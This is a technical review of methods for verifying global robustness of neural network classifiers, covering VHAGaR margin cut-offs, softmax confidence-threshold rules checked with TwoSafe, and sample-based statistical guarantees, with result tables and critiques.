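Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen work through a case in which a 3×3 black square covers the centre of an MNIST image. They ask whether the square can change a convolutional network's label from 2 to 3. The solver looks for two images that agree on the 775 pixels outside the square, with the nine pixels inside it black in the second image. The network must label the first image 2 and the second 3, and the solver maximises the margin of the first.

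VHAGaR's bounds met within the three-hour limit. If the network labels an image 2 with a margin above the cut-off, this square cannot change the label to 3, whatever the other 775 pixels contain. The solver also found an image at the cut-off whose label the square does change to 3.

The gap between the bounds was 10.1 for the plain program and 86.6 for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Two sampling methods estimated the cut-off at about a third of its true value. A user who used either estimate as the cut-off would trust some inputs whose labels the square can change.

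The guarantee doesn't rule out the square turning the same 2 into a 7, and it doesn't apply to a square one pixel to the left. However, VHAGaR can cover a range of positions in one run. On a network with 550 neurons, it took 3.3 minutes on average to cover 5×5 squares at 25 positions around the centre.

### Results on three image datasets

The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks of 20 to 2,077 neurons. The perturbations were changes in brightness or contrast, black squares, patches of arbitrary pixels, shifts, rotations and small changes to every pixel. The experiments ran on a server with eight GPUs, with a limit of three hours for each pair of an original class and a target class. Marabou can only check a given threshold, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen added a binary search to it.

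They report that the gap between the bounds averages 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, but they don't state a unit. Their tables give the bounds as percentages of the largest margin the network gives the class for any input. In the two main tables, the gaps average about 3 percentage points for VHAGaR and 212 for Marabou, so the 1.9 and 154.7 presumably come from a different average.

Marabou's average gap is also larger than it needs to be, because all its upper bounds exceed 100 percent, a margin that no input can reach. These bounds therefore prove nothing about any actual input. Capping them at 100 would still leave an average gap of about 84 points, so VHAGaR's advantage is real. However, in three rows for one MNIST network, Marabou's lower bound is higher than VHAGaR's upper bound. This is impossible if both tools are correct and the averages cover the same class pairs, and the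 paper does not explain it.

The table shows some results for that 550-neuron network. Margins are percentages of the largest possible margin, averaged over class pairs. The fourth column gives the highest margin at which a search of 70,000 dataset images found a label change.

| Perturbation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Dataset search | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each pixel changes by up to 0.05 | 23 | 44 | 12 | 180 |
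| brightness rises by up to 0.1 | 15 | 22 | 4 | 180 |
| 5×5 black square in a corner | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 9×9 black square near the centre | 36 | 36 | 9 | 1.2 |
| shift of 1 to 3 pixels both ways | 93 | 93 | 19 | 3.8 |
| rotation by 10 degrees | 80 | 81 | 11 | 1.6 |

The search is hardest when every pixel can change separately, because no pixel then has to be the same in the original and perturbed images. Covering part of the image with a black square leaves most pixels unchanged, so the upper and lower bounds usually meet within minutes.

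### Reading bounds that do not meet

Suppose the first row described a single pair of classes. The network's largest margin is 38.6, so the lower bound is a margin of about 8.9 and the upper bound is about 17.0. An image with a margin of 20 is proven stable against a switch to the target class. A threshold of 5 is too low, because the solver has found an image with a margin of about 8.9 whose label changes. Whether a threshold of 12 is high enough is unknown, because the solver has neither found nor ruled out an image with at least that margin whose label changes.

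A single counterexample anywhere in the input space refutes a threshold of 5, so the refutation does not show that every image with a margin of 5 is unstable. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen are imprecise when they write that, among the images labelled 5, only those with a margin above 13 are robust against a switch to 0. An image with a lower margin may also be robust, and a local check of that image can determine whether it is.

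The highest margin of any dataset image for this network is about 30 percent of the largest possible margin, again averaged over classes. In the first row, the proven region starts at the upper bound of 44 percent, so on these averages it contains no dataset images. More computing time could lower the upper bound, but not below 23 percent.

### Multiplying all scores by ten

Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by ten multiplies every score by ten. This leaves every label and its stability unchanged, but makes every margin, and therefore $m^*$, ten times as large. The example classifier then has scores $10x$ and 0, and with $r=0.4$ its cut-off rises from 0.4 to 4. A user who kept the old threshold of 0.4 would trust the input 0.05, whose margin is now 0.5, even though changing that input by 0.4 can flip its label.

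Users can therefore learn little about a network from its cut-off unless they also know the scale of its scores. When each pixel can change by up to 0.05, the cut-off is about 1.9 for an MNIST network with 100 neurons and about 37 for one with 2,077. But the larger network's largest margin is 147, compared with 3.3 for the smaller one, so its cut-off is only 25 percent of its largest margin, while the smaller network's is about 58 percent.

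Dividing the cut-off by the largest margin removes the effect of multiplying the scores, but the result depends on the input region. The example classifier's cut-off is 13 percent of the largest margin if inputs lie between −3 and 3, and 4 percent if they lie between −10 and 10. Coverage is a more useful measure. For inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3, it stays at 87 percent when the scores are multiplied by ten.

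The refusal rule in GloRo Nets does not have this problem, because its Lipschitz bounds grow with the scores. With scores $10x$ and 0 and a refusal radius of 0.4, the example classifier still refuses exactly the inputs with $|x|\le 0.4$.

A margin cut-off can show the effect of training when it is expressed as a percentage of the network's largest margin. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested two MNIST networks of the same size, one of which was trained with adversarial examples. For a brightness increase of up to 0.25, that network's cut-off was at most 38 percent, while its most confident dataset images reached 73 percent. The ordinary network's cut-off was at least 54 percent, but its most confident dataset images reached only 45 percent. Adversarial training therefore seems to have brought some real digits within the guarantee, although these averages do not show how many.

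### Images that nobody would submit

VHAGaR covers every possible image, including random noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen chose this because there is generally no formal description of the meaningful images that they could add to the program. Without one, covering every image is the safe choice, since a label that is stable for all images above a margin is also stable for the meaningful ones above it.

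The disadvantage is that one strange image can set the cut-off for every real one. The corner square in the table is the clearest example. MNIST digits have black corners, so blackening a corner normally changes nothing, and the dataset search found no label changes. But the cut-off is 9 percent, because VHAGaR also considers images with bright pixels in that corner. A user would have to distrust digits with margins below 9 percent even though the perturbation leaves them unchanged.

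The effect is much larger for shifts. The cut-off is 93 percent, but the highest margin at which a shift changed the label of a dataset image is 19 percent. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen find the high cut-offs for small shifts and rotations counterintuitive, since people barely notice such changes. Noise-like images probably explain much of this. Shifting a fine checkerboard by one pixel swaps its black and white pixels, while a handwritten stroke mostly overlaps its shifted copy. For real digits, the true cut-off lies between 19 and 93 percent, because a digit outside the dataset could change label at a higher margin than any digit in it.

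Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compare each upper bound with the highest margin in the dataset to show that their bounds are relevant to real images. On average, the bound is 0.9 times the highest margin, or 0.69 times without shifts and rotations. This is weak evidence because the comparison uses only the most confident images. At a ratio of 0.9, the bound covers only images with at least 90 percent of the highest margin, and there may be very few of them.

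The problem is smaller when inputs have known physical limits. A collision avoidance network has five inputs with clear ranges, so its users can exclude impossible values more easily than users of an image classifier, who would have to define what a realistic photograph looks like.

### Work since 2024

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, write that global verifiers still cannot handle networks as large as local verifiers can. Their method instead verifies local robustness around a set of test images, and saves time by checking similar neighbourhoods together. This is 2.3 times faster on average than checking them one by one, but it gives no guarantee for images outside the set.

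Fukuda and colleagues measure a threshold for the radius rather than the margin. They use binary search to find the largest $r$ at which SABRE can certify a given score tolerance.

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses binary search to find the lowest confidence threshold, rather than the smallest margin, at which labels are stable in networks built from logic gates. The perturbation flips up to a fixed number of bits in each numerical feature. The paper also checks whether any valid input reaches the threshold. On the Adult dataset, none did when four or five bits per feature could change, so the guarantee covered no valid inputs. A similar check on realistic images would make VHAGaR's results easier to interpret.

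Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, who developed VHAGaR, have since used a measured margin to protect privacy. *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) considers an attacker who sees only a network's labels and tries to learn about the people in its training data. The paper's system, LUCID, compares the network with every network that the same training would produce if one training example were missing. It then computes, for each label, the highest margin at which any of these networks would give a different answer.

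Above that margin, LUCID returns the label unchanged, because no single training example could have affected it. At or below it, LUCID picks the label partly at random. If the margin is 0.05, LUCID returns the label for scores of 0.6 and 0.4, which differ by 0.2, but adds noise for scores of 0.52 and 0.48, which differ by 0.04. In tests on four datasets, including Twitter spam accounts and credit card defaults, this lowered accuracy by 1.4 percent on average while completely hiding whether any one example was in the training data. Methods that add noise during training lowered accuracy by 12.7 percent and set a weaker limit on what someone could learn about one person from the labels. However, their guarantee applies to any training set, while LUCID's applies only to the given one.

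## Softmax confidence thresholds on one input or on both

VHAGaR's threshold is a margin, which means little unless the user also knows the scale of the scores. Softmax confidence always lies between 0 and 1, so a threshold such as 0.9 seems easier to choose. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues used such a threshold to carry the high-confidence property of Chen and colleagues over to neural networks:

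$$\forall x,x':\ \|x-x'\|\le r\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{conf}(x)>\tau\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{label}(x)=\mathrm{label}(x')$$

The asymmetric confidence rule applies when at least one input of a close pair, either the original or the altered one, is confident. It therefore forbids changing a confident prediction of A to a prediction of B at any confidence, or a low-confidence prediction of B to a confident prediction of A.

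The example classifier has a confidence of 0.599 at a distance of 0.4 from the boundary. With $r=0.4$, the rule holds for $\tau=0.6$, because every input with confidence above 0.6 is more than 0.4 from the boundary and cannot cross it. The rule fails for $\tau=0.55$, because the input 0.3 has a confidence of 0.57 and can move across the boundary to −0.1.

The same formula can express fairness if it compares inputs that differ in a sensitive attribute and are otherwise close. The network must then give two loan applicants who differ only in gender the same answer whenever its confidence in either case exceeds the threshold.

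### Estimating confidence from the margin

Athavale and colleagues extended Marabou, the verifier that VHAGaR later competed against, and gave it two copies of the network. Like Reluplex, Marabou cannot handle the exponentials in softmax, so they estimate the confidence from the margin. With $n$ classes, the runner-up trails the winner by exactly the margin and every other class trails by at least that much, so

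$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-\mathrm{margin}(x)}}\ \le\ \mathrm{conf}(x)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathrm{margin}(x)}}$$

The confidence equals the lower limit when all the losing classes have the same score. It comes close to the upper limit when the runner-up's score is far above those of the other losing classes. Each limit is an S-shaped curve, approximated to within 0.005 by 35 straight line segments.

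With two classes, the limits coincide. With more, they are furthest apart when $e^{-\mathrm{margin}(x)}=1/\sqrt{n-1}$, where the gap is

$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2}$$

This is about 0.17 for three classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten, and the straight pieces add at most 0.01. To prove the rule for a three-class network at $\tau$, the verifier has to check every input whose estimated confidence exceeds $\tau-0.17$. If it finds no violation, the rule holds at $\tau$. Any counterexample it finds may be spurious, because the real confidence may be below $\tau$.

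In their 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues write that this error grows linearly with the number of classes and reaches 0.40 for five. But the formula gives at most 0.34 for five classes, even with the error from the straight pieces included, and the error levels off towards 1 as the number of classes grows. Either way, the method is a poor fit for networks with many classes. The 2024 paper limits it to between two and five classes.

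### Searching for the lowest threshold

Binary search can estimate the lowest threshold at which the rule holds. It starts at 0.5, moves to 0.75 if the rule fails there, and keeps halving the remaining interval until it is no wider than 0.05. In the example with $r=0.4$, the rule fails at 0.5, holds at 0.75 and 0.625, and fails at 0.5625 and 0.594, so the search returns 0.625, slightly above the true value of 0.599.

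Athavale and colleagues tried this in 2024 on four networks with at most 50 neurons each. The networks predict whether a borrower is a good credit risk, whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a law student will pass the bar exam, and how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy | Robustness reported for confidence above |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 | 71% | 0.75 |
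| Adult (income) | 2 | 77% | 0.5 |
| Law School | 2 | 94% | 0.5 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 3 | 74% | 0.5 |

The search on German Credit took 45 seconds, and each proof on the other three networks took 50 seconds or less. The COMPAS threshold needs a correction because the soundness theorem assumes an estimated confidence above 0.5. With three classes, the theorem therefore covers only inputs whose real confidence is above about 0.67.

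On German Credit, Athavale and colleagues tested distances from 0.001 to 1.0 and conclude that above a confidence of 0.75 the network is robust "for all input distances". Taken literally, this includes an $r$ that spans the whole input space, where a single input above $\tau$ would force every other input to share its label. But the counterexamples below 0.7 show that the network uses both labels, so no input could have a confidence above 0.75, and the guarantee would cover none. Whether the tested distances span the whole space depends on the scale of the features, which they do not report. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 is enough.

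The thresholds of 0.5 raise a similar doubt. With two classes, every input off the boundary has a confidence above 0.5, so at $\tau=0.5$ the rule is nearly the same as the original equal-label rule. By the chain argument, a network can satisfy that rule only if changing the continuous features never changes the label. The Adult and Law School networks may behave like this. For example, a Law School network that predicts a pass for everyone would be perfectly robust, and it would be 94 percent accurate if 94 percent of the students pass.

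The fairness results are more informative because one of them includes a confident failure. For German Credit, neither gender nor age could change the label at any confidence above 0.5. For COMPAS, Marabou found a pair of defendants with different ethnicities and different labels. When Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on this pair, the confidence was 0.969. They also proved that no such pair exists above 0.999, which took almost three hours. It is unknown whether one exists between 0.969 and 0.999.

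### Requiring confidence from both inputs

The asymmetric rule counts it as a violation when a small change turns a confident answer into an unconfident one with another label. In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues argued that this is often too strict. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95 percent confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60 percent. If the system rejects every answer below 80 percent, it never acts on "cat", and the change does little harm. A confident "cat" would be a different matter. Their symmetric confidence rule therefore applies only when both inputs are confident:

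$$\forall x,x':\ \|x-x'\|\le r,\ \mathrm{conf}(x)>\tau\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{conf}(x')>\tau\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{label}(x)=\mathrm{label}(x')$$

The asymmetric rule implies the symmetric one at the same $r$ and $\tau$. If both inputs of a close pair have confidence above $\tau$, then the first one does, so the asymmetric rule requires them to have the same label. The implication also holds if the symmetric rule uses a higher threshold.

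The example classifier shows that the reverse is false. At $\tau=0.75$, an input is confident if it is more than $\ln 3\approx1.10$ from the boundary. Confident inputs with different labels are therefore more than 2.19 apart, so the symmetric rule holds at $r=1.5$. The asymmetric rule fails for the inputs 1.1 and −0.4, which are 1.5 apart. The first has label A with confidence just above 0.75, and the second has label B with confidence 0.60.

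The midpoint argument used for GloRo Nets gives a partial converse. If the asymmetric rule holds at $r/2$ and the input region contains the midpoint of any two of its points, the symmetric rule holds at $r$. In the example, the asymmetric rule holds at a radius of 0.75 with $\tau=0.75$, so the symmetric rule holds at 1.5.

The symmetric rule also allows a lower threshold. For the example classifier with $r=0.4$, $\tau$ must be at least 0.599 under the asymmetric rule but only 0.550 under the symmetric one. If inputs are spread evenly between −3 and 3, the classifier's confidence reaches these thresholds on 87 and 93 percent of them, respectively. GloRo's refusal rule gave the same percentages at radii $r$ and $r/2$.

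### A system that withholds its unconfident answers

The refusal rule and the symmetric rule are equivalent for any classifier once its label is replaced with $\bot$ at every input whose confidence is at most $\tau$. A close pair then breaks the refusal rule exactly when both inputs get real labels and the labels differ, and the same pairs break the symmetric rule.

A GloRo Net satisfies its refusal rule automatically because it uses Lipschitz bounds to decide when to refuse. A confidence threshold, however, guarantees robustness only after a verifier has proved that the threshold is high enough for that particular network.

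The equivalence also means that the symmetric rule protects a system only if it withholds answers with confidence at or below $\tau$. Many programs instead use the label with the highest score, however low that score is. For such a program, the switch from "dog" at 95 percent to "cat" at 60 percent is a successful attack, and the symmetric rule permits it. Displaying the confidence next to the label does not prevent this if the program that receives the output ignores the confidence.

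An attacker can still exploit a system that withholds these answers by starting from an unconfident input. At $r=1.5$ and $\tau=0.75$, the example classifier would send −0.4 to a human reviewer, with B as its tentative label. If the attacker moves the input to 1.1, the classifier confidently answers A, and the system accepts that answer without review. The symmetric rule allows this because the original answer was not confident, while the asymmetric rule forbids it. The asymmetric rule is therefore better where attackers tend to start with borderline cases, such as loan applications that would otherwise be checked manually.

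### How TwoSafe follows two inputs at once

Athavale and colleagues built TwoSafe, which checks both rules by comparing two runs of the same network on different inputs. It extends VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) that compares two networks on the same input. Like SABRE, TwoSafe tracks the difference between the two runs directly instead of subtracting two separate estimates.

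TwoSafe describes a set of values as a zonotope, which is a centre plus several independent movements away from it. An input between 0 and 1, for example, is $0.5+0.5a$, where $a$ ranges from −1 to 1. Linear steps in the network transform a zonotope exactly, as does a ReLU whose input keeps the same sign across the whole set. If the input can have either sign, the tool approximates the ReLU with a straight line and adds a new movement large enough to cover the error. These errors add up. In a tiny network with two inputs and two ReLUs, the method gives an output range of 0 to 3, although the true range is 0 to 2.

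The inputs of the two runs must be close but not identical, which is surprisingly awkward to express. If both runs share the same movement $a$, they always receive the same input and the tool misses every violation. If each has its own, the inputs can be a full unit apart. TwoSafe combines the two ideas. For inputs between 0 and 1 and $r=0.1$, it writes

$$x=0.5+0.45a+0.05b,\qquad x'=0.5+0.45a+0.05c$$

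where $a$, $b$ and $c$ each range from −1 to 1. The shared part moves both inputs together, and the private parts let each move by up to 0.05 on its own. The difference is $0.05(b-c)$, which is at most 0.1 in either direction. Athavale and colleagues proved with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that this covers every pair within the allowed distance and no others.

At the output, TwoSafe goes through every pair of different classes $j$ and $k$. It checks whether the zonotopes leave room for $j$ to win in the first run and $k$ in the second, each with a margin of at least

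$$m=\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

This condition is linear, so a standard solver can handle it. It is also safe, because the upper limit on confidence given earlier means that any input with confidence above $\tau$ has a margin above $m$. For the asymmetric rule, TwoSafe sets the second threshold to 0.5, which makes the second margin zero, so class $k$ only has to have the highest score.

TwoSafe therefore proves a margin rule, and the proof may also cover inputs with confidence below $\tau$. With five classes and $\tau=0.9$, the required margin is 2.20, and some inputs with a confidence of only 0.69 reach it. At $\tau=0.99$, the required margin is higher, and an input needs a confidence of at least 0.96 to reach it. The condition thus becomes more precise as $\tau$ rises, while the 2024 method lowers the threshold by the same amount everywhere.

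If the solver finds no possible violation, the rule holds. If it finds one, TwoSafe runs the network to check whether the violation is real. When TwoSafe can neither prove the rule nor confirm a violation, it cuts one of the movements in half and examines the two parts separately. Cutting the input range itself would miss any pair with one input on each side of the cut.

### Results on three larger networks

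Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on the Law School network and on three much larger ones. The LHC network, which classifies particles at CERN, has 16 inputs and 80 ReLUs. The ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. The HAR network, which recognises activities such as walking and standing, takes 561 sensor features as input and has 500 ReLUs. They set a time limit of two hours.

| Network | $r$ | $\tau$ | Asymmetric rule | Symmetric rule |
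|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.6 | timed out | timed out |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.7 | timed out | timed out |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | timed out | proved (58 s) |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved (0.7 s) | proved (38 s) |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved (2.4 s) | proved (5.4 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timed out | proved (6,914 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved (6,742 s) | proved (6,355 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved (182 s) | proved (146 s) |
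| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 to 0.99 | proved (1 to 2 s) | proved (6 to 12 s) |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | false (11 s) |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.7 | out of memory | timed out |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | timed out | timed out |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timed out | proved (11 s) |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved (2.5 s) | proved (7.2 s) |

The HAR results are the strongest. They cover the whole normalised input space, in which each of the 561 features runs from −1 to 1, and a radius of 0.01 lets every feature change by 1/200 of its range at once. TwoSafe completed every HAR proof without splitting the problem. However, the network was easy to verify for its size because its training included a penalty on large weights, which also helps with other verification problems.

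The 2024 method proved nothing on these three networks. It ran out of memory on HAR. On LHC and ACAS Xu, it either timed out or returned counterexamples that Athavale and colleagues mark as spurious, which leaves open whether real ones exist. For LHC at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7, neither tool proves or refutes either rule.

For ACAS Xu, "global" covers only a narrow part of the input space. The two angles range from −0.5 to 0.5 in normalised units, but the distance varies only from 0.6 to 0.6799, and the two speeds vary by 0.05 each. Even for this region, the symmetric proof at $\tau=0.6$ took 168,798 splits.

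This network's lowest score marks the best advisory, so it is also unclear what softmax confidence means for it. Athavale and colleagues define the label as the class with the highest score and do not mention reversing the scores' signs. If they didn't reverse them, their result concerns the worst advisory. A collision avoidance system also cannot simply withhold a low-confidence advisory, so the asymmetric rule suits it better.

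### Which rules are false and which are merely unproved

TwoSafe proved the weaker symmetric rule but not the asymmetric one in three rows: LHC at 0.8, ACAS Xu at 0.6, and HAR with $r=0.01$ at 0.9. The asymmetric check timed out in all three, so nobody knows whether the asymmetric rule is false for these networks or just hard to prove. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. The one-input example classifier is the only case in the paper where the symmetric rule holds and the asymmetric one certainly fails.

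The ACAS Xu row is especially weak evidence for a difference between the rules. The symmetric proof took 6,914 of the 7,200 seconds allowed, so the asymmetric check may have needed only a little more time. The HAR row is more suggestive, because one proof took 11 seconds while the other check ran for more than two hours without an answer.

One row that Athavale and colleagues call inconclusive can be decided from the logical relation between the rules. For HAR with $r=0.01$ and $\tau=0.6$, TwoSafe found two close inputs with different labels, both with confidence above 0.6. This pair also breaks the asymmetric rule, so that rule is false at 0.6, although the direct check ran out of memory.

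Proofs carry over in the other direction, from the asymmetric rule to the symmetric one. The asymmetric rule holds for HAR at $r=0.01$ and $\tau=0.99$, so by the midpoint argument the symmetric rule holds at $r=0.02$, a radius not in the table. On LHC and HAR, the asymmetric proofs were faster wherever both succeeded, so a user who wants the symmetric rule might as well try the asymmetric one first.

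### How fast confidence rises near the boundary

Both rules rely on confidence being low near a decision boundary. On the boundary itself, confidence is at most one half, because at least two classes tie for the highest probability. But the asymmetric rule requires confidence to stay at or below $\tau$ at every input within $r$ of an input with a different label, and an ordinary network's confidence may rise too quickly away from the boundary to satisfy this.

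Multiplying the example classifier's scores by ten leaves its boundary at 0 but raises its confidence from 0.60 to 0.98 at a distance of 0.4 from the boundary. Real image classifiers can be at least as steep. The margin of the standard classifier from *Lipschitz Thinking* falls from 10.2 to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. If that classifier had ten classes, its starting confidence would be above 0.999. It would then break the asymmetric rule at $r=0.07$ even for $\tau=0.999$, provided the label changes just beyond the tie.

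In 2024, Athavale and colleagues left the quality of the confidence values to research on calibration. If a classifier is calibrated, then, for instance, 80 percent of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. They noted that a network with low confidence everywhere satisfies their rule trivially, but argued that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway because it is miscalibrated.

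This reply is only half convincing, because calibration can also work against the rule. Suppose the true classes in the example switch at 0, so the classifier is always right. To be calibrated, it would have to be almost certain everywhere, including right next to the boundary, and would then break both rules at any ordinary threshold. The original version, with its gentle slope, satisfies the rules because it is underconfident. Calibration concerns how often answers are right, while the rules concern how far a confident input is from inputs with another label.

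Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a network, divides all scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. This changes no labels, but it changes which inputs exceed $\tau$. With two classes and a constant of 2, an input with a confidence of 0.9 drops to 0.75, so a proof at 0.9 for the original network becomes a proof at 0.75 for the scaled one. The lower threshold looks like a stronger guarantee but covers exactly the same inputs. A threshold should therefore be reported with the constant, and anyone who recalibrates a network after verification has to convert the threshold too.

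### Confident mistakes

Published measurements disagree on whether current networks are too confident. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and about 0.994 for a CIFAR-100 classifier, so more than half of the images would exceed a threshold of 0.99 for both classifiers. *ADS-C* calls this overconfidence, but the medians alone don't show that, since a network that is nearly always right should be very confident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that current vision models tend to be underconfident, while older ones are more overconfident when the images are corrupted. The same $\tau$ may therefore exempt very few inputs for one network and most inputs for another.

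A threshold can also stop working when the data change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers for satellite and aerial images, using temperature scaling fitted on clear images. Under heavy artificial cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400 without the scaling and 0.403 with it. Combining several models helped somewhat, and a different type of output layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) points out that changes in how common each class is can also make confidence misleading.

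None of this invalidates a proof that the symmetric rule holds over the whole input region, since such a proof also covers cloudy images. But withholding unconfident answers works less well, because more of the answers above $\tau$ are then wrong. A confident wrong answer can also be stable, in which case it satisfies both rules.

*RAT* (2025) compared how well different measurements separate right answers from wrong ones. All of them got worse as the confidence threshold rose, but distance to the nearest change of label got worse more slowly than softmax confidence. This gives some support to distance-based refusal rules, such as those in GloRo Nets, at least for catching confident mistakes.

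An attacker can aim for mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. *SoundBreak* (2026) altered only the sound to attack models that process video, sound and text. One attack succeeded 96 percent of the time on a question-answering dataset, while average confidence fell only from 0.930 to 0.850. On another dataset, two of the attacks slightly raised the models' confidence. These confidence figures measure the probability of the generated words rather than a classifier's softmax confidence, so they apply only loosely to classifiers. They still suggest that a threshold of, say, 0.8 would let many attacked answers through.

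*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* warns that detectors of adversarial inputs often look good against fixed attacks but fail against an attacker who knows how they work. A confidence threshold is a simple detector of this kind, and an attacker who knows it will look for an input that gets a wrong label with confidence just above $\tau$. A proof of the symmetric rule is most useful here because it covers every attack of size at most $r$ that starts from a confident input, including attacks designed around the threshold. Without such a proof, an attack may succeed, as in the HAR counterexample at 0.6, where both inputs would pass the check and get different labels.

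### How many real inputs exceed the threshold

Athavale and colleagues do not report the rule's coverage, the share of real inputs with confidence above $\tau$, in either their 2024 or their 2026 paper. The 2024 paper gives each network's accuracy but not how many of the 1,000 German Credit applicants get a confidence above 0.75.

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues checked whether any input reaches the threshold. TwoSafe checks the centre of each zonotope, and it found a confident input for every network except ACAS Xu. All the proofs for ACAS Xu may therefore hold only because no input reaches the threshold. The network has five classes, so equal scores would give each a confidence of 0.2. Reaching 0.6 takes a margin of at least 0.41, which the scores in that narrow region may never produce. Athavale and colleagues kept the results because ACAS Xu is a widely used benchmark.

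*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* uses a more thorough check. In its networks, each class collects votes, and the confidence is the winning class's share of all votes. A verifier can represent this share exactly, without approximating softmax. The paper confirms that at least one valid input reaches each fairness threshold it found. Without the corresponding check for robustness, the networks that failed it on the Adult data would have looked like successes.

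The symmetric rule can hold trivially even when some inputs are confident. If only one class ever reaches $\tau$, no two confident inputs can have different labels, so the rule holds however sharply the network's scores change. For HAR, the counterexample at $\tau=0.6$ shows that at least two activities exceed that confidence somewhere in the input space. At $\tau=0.9$, where TwoSafe proved the rule for the same radius, a user would still need to count the confident recordings of each activity to check that more than one reaches the threshold.

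## Statistical guarantees that depend on confidence

The largest network tested with TwoSafe has 500 ReLUs, and many of the checks timed out. A user with a much larger network can accept a guarantee about most inputs instead of all. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) sample inputs from the data, measure how robust each one is, and bound how often a confident input is unstable. The number of samples needed does not depend on the network's size, and the largest network they tested has about 9.5 million parameters.

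### From all confident inputs to most of them

Let $\mathrm{rob}(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different label. The rule is

$$\Pr\bigl(\mathrm{rob}(X)<r\ \big|\ \mathrm{conf}(X)\ge\tau\bigr)<\eta$$

where $X$ is a random input from the data and $\eta$ is the share of failures that the user tolerates. The asymmetric confidence rule allows no confident input to fail, even one that would never occur in practice. With $\eta=0.01$, the statistical rule lets up to one in a hundred confident inputs fail, and the user does not know which ones.

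Suppose inputs to the example classifier are spread evenly between −5 and 5. With $r=0.4$, 8 percent of them can change label. All of these have a confidence below 0.6, so no confident inputs fail at $\tau=0.6$. At $\tau=0.55$, about 4.2 percent of the confident inputs fail, which violates the exact rule but satisfies the statistical rule for $\eta=0.05$.

### The test around each sampled input

Inputs are sampled at random, but the test around each one searches for the worst case, the smallest change that alters the label. Blohm and colleagues let the user choose the test, and the meaning of the guarantee depends on that choice.

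They mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the image in many small steps towards a different label. They take the distance at which the label first changes as the measured radius. An attack can miss a closer label change, so this radius may be too large. A guarantee based on PGD therefore covers only what this attack can find. They check the result on new images with the same attack, which would not reveal the error.

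The alternative is auto_LiRPA, a verifier that calculates safe bounds on the scores around an input. A binary search then uses these bounds to find a radius within which the label provably cannot change, though this radius may be smaller than the true one. Blohm and colleagues also tried Marabou, but it took too much computation for repeated experiments.

### How many inputs to sample

The test gives two numbers for each input, its radius and its confidence, which can be plotted as a point. For a given $r$ and $\tau$, the failures are the points in one corner of the graph, where the radius is below $r$ and the confidence is at least $\tau$. The sample must be large enough to put at least one point in every such corner that has a probability of $\varepsilon$ or more. A sample that does this is called an ε-net. Any corner that contains no sample points then has a probability below $\varepsilon$.

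A random sample of size $s$ achieves this with probability at least $1-\delta/2$ if

$$s\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon\ln 2}\Bigl(\ln\frac{2}{\delta}+2\ln(2s)\Bigr)$$

apart from a tiny correction. The 2 in front of the last logarithm measures how complicated the corners are. It would be the same for a network with more inputs, classes or parameters, because the graph always has two axes.

For the PGD experiments, Blohm and colleagues chose $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.01$. The fraction is then about 28,854, and $\ln(2/\delta)$ is 5.30. Since $s$ appears on both sides, we can solve for it by repeated substitution. With $s=1{,}000{,}000$, the bracket is 34.32 and the right-hand side is about 990,140. Substituting that value gives about 989,570, and further substitutions soon settle close to the 989,534 images they used.

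Halving $\varepsilon$ slightly more than doubles the required sample, while making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller adds only about 14 percent. A user who fixed a single $r$ and $\tau$ in advance would need about 53,000 images without a failure to get the same $\varepsilon$. The other 940,000 or so are needed to cover every $r$ and $\tau$ at once, which lets the user pick both after seeing the results.

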